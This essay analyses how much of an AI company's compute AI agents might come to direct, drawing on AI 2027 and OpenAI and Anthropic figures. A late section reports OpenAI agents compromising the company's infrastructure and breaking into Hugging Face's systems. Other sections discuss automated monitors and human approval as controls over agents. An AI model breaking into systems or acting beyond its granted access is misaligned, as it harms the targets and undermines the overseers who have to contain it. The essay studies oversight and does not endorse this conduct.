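Getting the split somewhat wrong also lowers research output only slightly. With a at 0.15, doubling the workers' share from 6% to 12% of all compute, by taking compute from experiments, lowers output by about 6%, and halving it to 3% lowers output by about 3%. So even a company that agreed with AI 2027 about the value of experiments might run twice as many agents for a practical reason, such as saving staff time.

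### What the simple case leaves out

The formula leaves out human researchers. While AIs are taking over people's work, a company may give them a growing share of its chips even if labour and experiments are complements, because the AIs replace salaried staff as well as using compute that could go to experiments. Dean's figures follow this pattern, with the workers' share of the combined budget rising from 20% in 2024 to 40% in 2026, then falling through 2027.

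The share of compute going to automated research has probably begun to rise. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Total agent use inside the company, counted in tokens, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI doesn't give the starting share, which can't have been above 1%. The share could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, for example, or from 0.2% to 20%. A share of 1% would be far below AI 2027's figures, while 20% would be above them.

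The formula also leaves out training runs and synthetic data, which together take 42% of compute at the end of 2027 in AI 2027. Experiments may lose much of their value if the company doesn't have enough compute to train a model that uses the results. The formula also treats all chips as equally good for running AI workers and running experiments, whereas Dean expects most AI workers to run on specialised chips with twice the H100's ratio of memory bandwidth to processing power. A company that had bought many of these chips would lose some efficiency if it moved them to experiments.

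A company can use the same compute to run many small AIs or a few very capable ones, and the two may not be equally useful for its research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between progress that gets more research work from each chip and progress that lets AIs do tasks only people could do before. It leaves to later work the question of how compute is divided among all its uses in research.

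### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data combine headcounts, pay, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, that suggests they could use it in place of labour.

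Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. If it applied to AI workers, the company in the table above would give them 96% of the budget. The second estimate measures experiments relative to the size of the company's main training runs, because a test that was realistic for a small model may be a poor guide to a large one. On this measure, each experiment became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

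The first estimate falls to 1.49, with an error margin that includes 1, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. But the second estimate stays near or below zero in every version.

Whitfill and Wu lacked good data on experiment compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a much smaller share for training when they counted only the runs that led to released models. Those runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, compared with roughly 10% at OpenAI. Part of the difference from Whitfill and Wu's assumption arises because what a company reports as training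 can include large experiments.

A constant error in this ratio wouldn't change the elasticity estimates, which depend on changes over time. But if compute for experiments grew faster or slower than compute for training runs, both estimates could be wrong. The second estimate is especially prone to this error, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed in the data.

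Newer work hasn't resolved the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They also found no data on what share of R&D spending AI companies use to run models, so outsiders can't infer the answer from what companies do. Other papers rely on assumptions. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets the elasticity between scientists and compute at 1, and *Efficiency vs Capability* treats the tasks in AI research as complements.

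These estimates are also hard to apply to 2027 because Whitfill and Wu counted only human labour, assuming that AIs contributed nothing to research before 2025. Data on a company that grew from 500 researchers to 1,000 is weak evidence about one that grows from 300,000 AI workers to 600,000. So AI 2027's 6% is a reasonable guess if experiments are scarce, but the data is also consistent with a share several times larger.

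### Are experiments the bottleneck?

People who think experiments limit AI research point out that ideas eventually have to be tested at a realistic scale. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and frontier models keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better pre-training algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. If some improvements work only in very large models, even brilliant automated researchers would still have to wait for more chips.

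In the simple formula, if *a* is 0.15, AI workers that did ten times as much work would multiply research output by only 1.4, and workers that did a thousand times as much would multiply it by 2.8. In AI 2027, the progress multiplier rises from 4 to 2,000 during 2027. Adding research labour couldn't produce that increase if labour matters as little as the scenario's own compute split implies.

The reply is that better researchers also get more from each experiment. They discard bad ideas sooner, design cleaner tests and learn more from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's example, if results from models a thousandth of frontier size carry over to full-size models, the chips for one full-size test are enough for a thousand small ones. If AIs could learn as much from an experiment as people learn from one ten times the size, that would be like having ten times the experiment compute. With *a* =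 0.15, it would raise output about sevenfold.

This makes AI 2027 more coherent, because a company can give 6% of its compute to AI workers and still progress very fast if the workers have excellent research taste. But the scenario then depends heavily on that skill. If AIs write code a thousand times faster than people but choose experiments no better, research slows to a small fraction of the projected pace.

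Some efficiency gains have a low limit. As Cunningham and colleagues note, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, researchers can at most double its speed. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Better ideas about what to train may allow much larger gains, but they are harder to check.

Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning larger models and looked for algorithms to suit them. A company short of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work at small scale, and AI workers might find some quickly. The past pattern therefore need not continue.

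Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strongly better AIs speed up research overall. They calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra staff or compute if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since early 2025. That estimate relies on Anthropic staff's report that AI made them four times as productive, a figure the researchers consider very likely too high. They also think the effect is getting stronger.

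In one version of their method, this gain equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers, times an exponent of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold, while AI 2027's split would give a gain of at most about 4%. This is weak evidence against the scenario, because the exponent comes from old studies of different tasks. Still, anyone who expects both a small share for AI workers and runaway progress needs to explain where the extra gain comes from. Better research taste is the most obvious candidate.

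### Why a company might take compute from customers

The second guess is that external deployment falls from 28% of compute in 2026 to 13% in the last quarter of 2027. Customers still get more compute for most of this period because the company's total grows so fast. Dean's figures imply that compute for customers rises from 1.1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.2 million in the third quarter of 2027, then drops by about a tenth in the last quarter, its only decline in this period.

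Dean also projects that revenue will grow from $45 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027. Average compute for customers grows only about 1.6 times, so the company would have to earn almost twice as much per unit of compute. That is quite plausible. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on serving customers rose sixfold in a year, from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.84 in the first half of 2026, according to figures Tom's Hardware took from its prospectus.

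By the same figures, moving a dollar of compute from customers to research would cost Anthropic about $5.50 in revenue at the 2026 average, after partner fees and marketing. The true cost may be lower, because a company short of chips can turn away its least profitable customers first. Even so, research would have to be very valuable to justify the move financially, and most of its benefits would come later.

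Anthropic has favoured research even while it had more demand than it could serve. The share of its compute spending that went to serving customers fell over the past year to at most 27%. That fall was about as large as the one in AI 2027, though it started from a much higher share, and it is the best evidence that a leading company would behave as the scenario assumes.

Anthropic still spent 2.3 times as much on serving customers as a year earlier, while its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Serving also became more efficient. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Some of the shift may also be due to timing. Anthropic attributes part of the change in its revenue per compute dollar to having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a company can use new chips for research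 until customers need them.

OpenAI moved towards a roughly even split of compute between research and serving customers in 2025, so a leading company doesn't always favour research. In July 2026, OpenAI said demand for its models was growing faster than capacity, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol to help make serving more efficient. It could use any chips this frees for research, but it could equally use them to serve customers who are waiting. It hasn't published the split for 2026.

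### Funding and competition

A company can spend little on serving customers for a while if investors pay for its research. Epoch AI's figures for two smaller companies provide examples. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on running models for users, so the users' share was about 21%. In the first half of the year, Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million, so the users' share was about 5%. AI 2027's 13% share for users lies between the two. However, neither company had many customers to lose, as their revenues in those periods were only $53 million and $27 million.

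Anthropic is much larger and also has plenty of money. thezvi reports that it has $131 billion on hand, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* says its share sale could raise up to $100 billion more. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. It could give up billions of dollars in sales without running out of cash soon.

Anthropic's contracts limit how long it could do so. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, which is more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Its cash on hand would cover about 15 months of these payments, so Anthropic needs many more paying customers, or investors who believe it will have them. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance their spending largely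 from investment, so investors' expectations matter as much as current sales.

Competition gives companies reasons to devote either more or less compute to automated research. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AIs improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A leading company may also be hard to catch. Epoch AI argues that even a rival that immediately understood how a new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader kept advancing.

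Serving customers can help rivals catch up. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If most of the money spent developing a model goes to finding out what works, a company that releases its best model lets competitors learn from its experiments for less than it would cost to run them. This supports the assumption in AI 2027 that the leader would delay releases once its models became very useful for its own research.

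A company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026. thezvi considers this a slowdown and attributes it partly to Anthropic's models being less impressive than its competitors'. The leading company in AI 2027 can perhaps ignore this risk because its older models still beat what others sell, but a company only a month or two ahead would be less free to hold back its best model.

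It is easy to believe that customers' share of compute could fall to around 25%, since Anthropic is nearly there. No company with more than $100 billion in revenue has let it fall to 13%, and managers would probably do so only if they thought a few months of faster research were worth more than tens of billions of dollars in sales. They might well think so if AIs had just made research ten times faster. If the speed-up were smaller, customers would probably keep a larger share.

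### What different choices would do to AI control

The next table starts from AI 2027's figures for the last quarter of 2027 and changes one choice at a time. Where customers get more compute, the extra comes from all research uses in proportion to their shares, and monitoring stays at 4%.

| Company's choice | Used by AI workers | Directed, if AIs run only the workers and experiments | Directed, if AIs run all research |
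|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's split | 6% | 41% | 83% |
| Twice the compute for workers, less for experiments | 12% | 41% | 83% |
| Customers keep 28% | 5% | 34% | 68% |
| Customers get half | 3% | 23% | 46% |

If customers kept the 28% of compute they had in 2026, AIs could still direct up to about two thirds of the company's compute. Even with OpenAI's 2025 split, they could direct up to almost half.

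A real company probably wouldn't cut all research proportionally. Experiments might lose the most, because small ones are easier to pause than a large training run. If customers kept 28% of the compute and the extra chips all came from experiments, the experiments' share would fall from 35% to 20%. AIs that ran only the workers and experiments would then direct 26% of the company's compute instead of 41%.

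## Whether companies would let AIs decide how compute is used

These shares show how much compute AIs could direct if they ran the research. A company's managers decide how much AIs actually direct and how much they can reassign without asking. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities. Anthropic has found no part of its AI research that its model Claude does entirely without people. Forecasters disagree about whether companies will keep people this involved as AIs improve.

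Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect companies to drop human approval because competition will make it too slow, as happens in AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in charge because a poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. According to The Decoder's summary of *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, Anthropic thinks it is on a path where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more while people still control its direction. Anthropic also describes a future in which AIs build their own successors.

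### What it costs to ask a person

Anthropic already has one bottleneck of this kind. Claude now writes so much of the company's code that human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up:

```
Overall speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p) / s)
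```

Here p is the share of the original time taken by steps that stay at human speed, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. Suppose approvals take 10% of a research project's time. If AIs make the rest twice as fast, the project goes 1.8 times as fast, which is only 9% slower than if approvals had sped up too. If AIs make the rest ten times as fast, the project goes 5.3 times as fast, which is 47% slower than if approvals had sped up equally. At a hundred times, it is more than 90% slower. Human approval could therefore slow a company's research only slightly for years and then, within a few months, begin to slow it greatly.

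This argument is much stronger for small experiments than for large training runs. If a person takes a day to approve a two-hour experiment, the result arrives in 26 hours instead of two. The same delay adds less than 2% to a two-month training run. Faster AIs don't shorten a large run much, because its length depends mostly on the chips.

A company could decide which runs to review by comparing the expected savings with the cost of the review. Let c be the compute cost of a run, q the chance that a reviewer would prevent the run from being wasted, and h the cost of the review, including the delay. Review is worthwhile when q × c exceeds h. The table uses invented values for q and h and a price of $2 an hour per H100.

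| Chance that review prevents a wasted run | Cost of one review | Smallest run worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $2,000 (1,000 H100-hours) |
| 1% | $200 | $20,000 (10,000 H100-hours) |
| 1% | $2,000 | $200,000 (100,000 H100-hours) |

As agents make fewer mistakes and delays cost more, the smallest run worth reviewing gets bigger. Even in the bottom row, a person would review a run that used 1,000 H100s for a week. So competition would probably lead companies to stop requiring approval for small experiments first and for the largest training runs last, if ever.

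A spending limit on each run is not enough, because an agent that launches a thousand runs at $2,000 each spends $2 million without asking anyone. The company would also need to limit the agent's total spending, which amounts to giving it a fixed budget. The calculation covers only wasted compute. An agent that breaks into another company's systems can do great harm with very few chips, so a company can't protect itself against this by reviewing only its expensive runs.

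The disagreement is therefore largely about how often agents make mistakes, how good they are at choosing experiments, and whether they stay within the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on this, mostly about their own agents.

### How much work OpenAI gives its agents

In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). OpenAI counts every eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

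Fortune (2026) describes this figure as three days of research output for every day that people work, which is an overstatement. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug and fails to fix it still adds a full workday to the figure. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more accurately treats the figure as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, which is different from the number of researchers they could replace.

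By October, the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers work five days out of seven, this is about eight agent-workdays per human workday, so agent use may have grown faster since August than a comparison of 3.1 with 5.7 suggests. But an agent running around the clock does three workdays every day, so just under two such agents per researcher could produce the 5.7.

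OpenAI also values the agents' work at the prices outside customers pay. The figures for September and October come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Daily agent use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

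At $2 an hour per H100, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for a day. The median researcher's agents probably use fewer chips than that, since list prices normally include a margin over the cost of the hardware. The dollar figures cover the compute used to run the agents but not the compute for any experiments the agents launch, so they give little information about how much compute the agents direct.

OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August. Agents may have helped, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot since its records began in January 2025, and researchers with more compute can run more experiments even without better agents.

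### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which also breaks the results down by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives two more rates from the same table.

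| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The difference between monitoring and launching runs matters a great deal for control of compute. An agent that monitors a run can warn a person that something looks wrong, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Launching a run commits chips to it. At a success rate of 35%, a company would need close to three attempts on average for each run an agent successfully launched by itself. For small runs that crash at once, the extra attempts might cost less than a researcher's time, but that success rate is far too low for launching a run on tens of thousands of chips.

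But neither kind of work requires an agent to decide which run is worth doing. If a researcher tells an agent to train a given model on a given dataset, the agent can launch the run successfully without making any research decisions. The 35% therefore measures how well agents carry out decisions about compute, and a company's agents could launch runs perfectly while people chose every run.

For the earlier results, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from the records whether each task succeeded and to estimate how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may well have been harder than average. It also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned over the summer to hand over tasks that agents do well, success rates would have risen even with the same model. If they moved on to harder tasks as the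 models improved, the rates would understate the improvement.

People also still help a lot with longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If this was still true in October, when agents succeeded on 35% of these tasks without help, they would have succeeded on at least 70% when people could intervene. A little attention from a researcher would then at least double the agents' success rate, which is a good commercial reason to keep people involved.

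However, each researcher has less attention to give each agent. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at the day's peak, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. A person who divides an eight-hour day equally among 16 agents has half an hour for each.

### Who decides what to test

OpenAI used a classification from Epoch AI to find out what kinds of research work agents do. Envisioning reports that Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho introduced it in June 2026 and modelled it on O*NET, a US government database of the tasks involved in roughly 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI considers O*NET's entries too vague for tracking the automation of AI research. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do.

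Epoch AI's version divides AI research into six phases, each with more detailed tasks below it:

| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware and serving |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work |
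| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

An AI with discretion over compute would do a good part of the work in the Decide phase. An AI that directs experiments also needs to do much of the work in the Design phase. Agents can do everything in the Build and Run phases while people still choose all the questions and set all the budgets.

OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produced in 2026 into these phases. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs have grown noticeably since. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

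This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of authority. An agent may write 50,000 words of code to run an experiment, while a decision to cancel a project and give its 10,000 chips to another takes one sentence. Even if agents began making such decisions, planning could still be a tiny share of their output. OpenAI's statement is better evidence because it is about who makes the decisions. OpenAI says people also judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

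OpenAI has also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers credited people with every central idea they named, and the models helped carry out those ideas. Infobae reports that this had begun to change with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his main idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

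The pre-training accounts are early evidence that agents at OpenAI have started to influence the choice of experiments. An agent that suggests a change to a researcher's idea has helped design the next test, even if the researcher approves every run. However, it is hard to tell whose idea something was after a long conversation, and researchers may prefer to remember good ideas as their own.

### What Anthropic's index measures

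Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September, rates how automated each kind of research task is on a six-level scale that Epoch AI developed. At the lowest level, AL0, people do the work without AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, an AI would find the problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

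In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic got these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the levels.

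Anthropic thus used Claude to rate Claude's work. The result could still be right, but a Claude grader could make the same mistakes as the Claude that did the research, such as accepting an agent's optimistic report of a finished task without checking it. Human raters could check a sample. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its own staff.

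The rise from under 1% to 26% may also make the underlying change look more sudden than it was. If Claude did most kinds of work at slightly below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have raised many of them to that level in a few months.

An AI that "leads" at AL4 has less authority than the word suggests, because someone still writes the high-level prompt. A manager might ask Claude to find out why a model does badly on long documents, and Claude could choose the experiments, run them and write up the results. But the manager has picked the problem and can limit how many chips Claude uses. Anthropic's index could reach 100% at AL4 with people still choosing every question and setting every budget. The index is therefore fairly good evidence that AIs direct more of the experiments within a project, but weak evidence about who divides compute between projects.

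The 26% of work that Claude leads also can't be converted into a share of compute. Fixing a data-processing script and designing a large training run are both tasks, but the training run may commit a million times as much compute. If Claude mostly leads small tasks, it could lead 26% of the work while directing only a few per cent of Anthropic's research compute.

Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. To calculate the second figure, Anthropic must have some way of separating AI-driven research from the rest. People may have given their agents more safety projects, so the higher share doesn't show that Claude chose to favour safety.

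### How good the agents' judgement is

Researchers at OpenAI mostly think they are still better than agents at judging which ideas are worth testing. They also rate their own judgement of code, data and scientific writing above that of agents, according to iXBT. One pre-training researcher agreed but wasn't at all sure that people would keep this advantage for long. TechRadar reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

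A test at Anthropic suggests that agents' judgement is improving. The company compared the next step a model chose during a research session with the one a person chose, according to gentic.news. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

The next step in a session might be to rerun a test with different settings, or to check whether an odd result comes from a bug. Researchers often find out within hours whether such small choices were good ones. Learning whether a project deserved 10,000 chips for six months takes far longer, and each company makes few decisions of that size. Companies could therefore trust agents to choose small experiments long before anyone has good evidence about how agents would divide a research budget.

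Agents also have trouble judging whether their own work is scientifically correct. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which OpenAI and academic partners used coding agents to update research software. In one, the team rebuilt a program that matches sequencing reads from cells to their places in a genome, and the new version agreed with the old one on more than 99.8% of 10,000 test reads. Across the projects, agents completed well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably tell whether the results were right, and much of the human work moved from writing code to checking it.

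The genome team could compare the new program with an old one, but a researcher testing a new way to train a model has no such reference, and a mistaken result may lead the company to use far more compute on a follow-up. Good results on software are therefore only limited evidence that a company could trust agents to choose its experiments. The projects are also outside AI research, and agents may do better at AI research because their developers have trained them on so much in-house code.

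Evidence from outside the companies supports this. During METR's 11-week investigation, Anthropic's staff told METR that research there advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

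Staff opinion is less reliable. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of another Anthropic survey in May, including its sample size and how it framed the questions. The same caution applies to researchers' claims that their own ideas are still better than an agent's.

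### Where agents already act without approval

Some agents already make small decisions about resources when they start other agents, called subagents. OpenAI's count of agents running at the same time includes both these subagents and the agents that researchers start. A person may have limited the number of subagents beforehand, but probably doesn't approve each one.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks all of their actions before they take effect, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000.

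People couldn't have made these checks. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, which is a month's work for about 16,000 people, three times as many as Anthropic employs. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends only about 50 of the most serious cases to staff.

Most of these decisions are probably trivial, such as opening a file or running a short test. Anthropic may still require a person to approve any action that uses many chips. But if an agent can launch a small job with only the monitor's automated check and no person's approval, the compute for that job is at AI discretion.

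Anthropic's customers seem to have supervised agents more closely, at least early in the year. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to Latent Space, a person appeared to be involved in about 73% of the agents' actions with software tools, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. About half were in software engineering, where a user can usually undo a bad change. People may reasonably give agents more freedom there than they would over spending, because a company can't recover chip time used on a pointless experiment.

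OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex became the main AI tool of the company's finance department around April. Most of what it produced for finance and business staff was ordinary knowledge work, and more than a quarter was coding. This makes agents more familiar to the staff who plan budgets, but OpenAI doesn't indicate that agents set any budgets themselves. Agents can still influence a spending decision without having authority over it, for example by building a spreadsheet that compares cloud contracts.

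Compute is also very scarce, which gives managers a reason to keep the larger decisions about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sees compute scarcity as a more central question for the company than what its models can do. When every team wants more chips, giving them to one project makes another wait. The team that loses out will want to hear the reasons from someone accountable for the decision, so managers may keep allocating compute even after an AI could do it slightly better.

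### How companies restricted agents in 2026

The case for keeping people in charge also depends on whether agents follow rules. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several other hacking incidents involving AI agents became public that year.

OpenAI reacted quickly and on 20 July shut down the service that ran the isolated software environments used in training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, tested its research environments for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. For the riskiest work, it uses stronger isolation and cuts agents off from the internet, according to *OpenAI заявила,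 що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, from the Ukrainian site Irtafax.

OpenAI gave up a lot by taking these measures. It asked 101 research staff what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that researchers value the agents highly. OpenAI was still willing to switch them off for a time despite having competitors, which is evidence against the view that competitive pressure always outweighs other concerns in the short run.

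It is harder to say whether restrictions would last. OpenAI resumed some work under tighter controls while the rest was still on hold. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked the leading companies to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If they all slowed down, each could keep requiring human approval without falling behind the others. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed the idea.

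Most of the new restrictions also limit what agents can reach, not which experiments they may choose. An agent confined to a well-guarded environment without internet access could still decide how to use 100,000 chips there. Companies might even feel safer giving agents more freedom over research once the agents can't get out, so stricter security could come with more AI discretion over compute.

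Monitoring might have the same effect. According to Irtafax, OpenAI says that monitoring can use about 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks, four times what Dean assumed. In AI 2027, agents use 6% of the leading company's compute at the end of 2027, so at that rate monitoring them would take another 1.2%. A company in a hurry would surely prefer monitoring to making every agent wait for a person. But the monitors are also AIs, so people would have to trust them as well as the agents.

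### How OpenAI reallocated compute in August

One of the restrictions shows how quickly people can reallocate compute. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the critical level of cyber capability, at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for much stricter protection. OpenAI then allowed work on Astra only in research environments with higher security.

Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. Together these percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips beforehand. If the chips beforehand count as 100, the change looks like this:

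| Models | Before the restriction | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The last column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. These numbers follow from OpenAI's percentages, but OpenAI doesn't publish them. Astra had already lost compute in July, and OpenAI had used most of what was left to test safety and security improvements, so the first column doesn't describe a normal week.

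OpenAI thinks researchers moved to other models while the restrictions limited work on Astra. Some researchers reported that they had found other uses for the chips. OpenAI describes this as a decision by people and does not suggest that agents chose the new uses, though agents may well have helped set up the runs.

So people found new work for about an eighth of this compute within a week. That is fast enough for decisions about projects that last months, so human approval needn't slow the largest allocations much. It would be far too slow for a team of agents starting a new experiment every few minutes.

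The restriction hardly reduced the total amount of training and experimentation. OpenAI concludes that compute affected by new controls will naturally flow into other research, and that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where that compute goes. The same would be true if agents controlled the chips. A manager who barred them from using the chips for one model would still have to decide whether they could choose the next use themselves or had to ask first.

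## How the dated predictions have compared with events

In the autumn of 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic still made the large decisions about compute. AI 2027 also has people making them then and for several months afterwards, so events have not yet tested its forecast of AI control, though they have tested its forecasts of compute, revenue and AI progress.

### How the AI Futures Project grades its scenario

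AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, which is roughly the actual progress by some date divided by the progress the scenario predicted by then. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as the scenario predicted.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real software bugs, the best score started at 72%, and AI 2027 predicted it would reach 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. Some predictions are easier to compare by date. AI 2027, published in April 2025, predicted that AI companies would reach a value of $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months instead of two, or about a third of the predicted pace.

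Other metrics were closer to the predictions. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, and compute growth was mostly on pace. The length of coding tasks that AIs complete 80% of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as it does in the forecasters' 2025 model, in a typical run that matches AI 2027's dates. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the forecasters first published, which contained an error.

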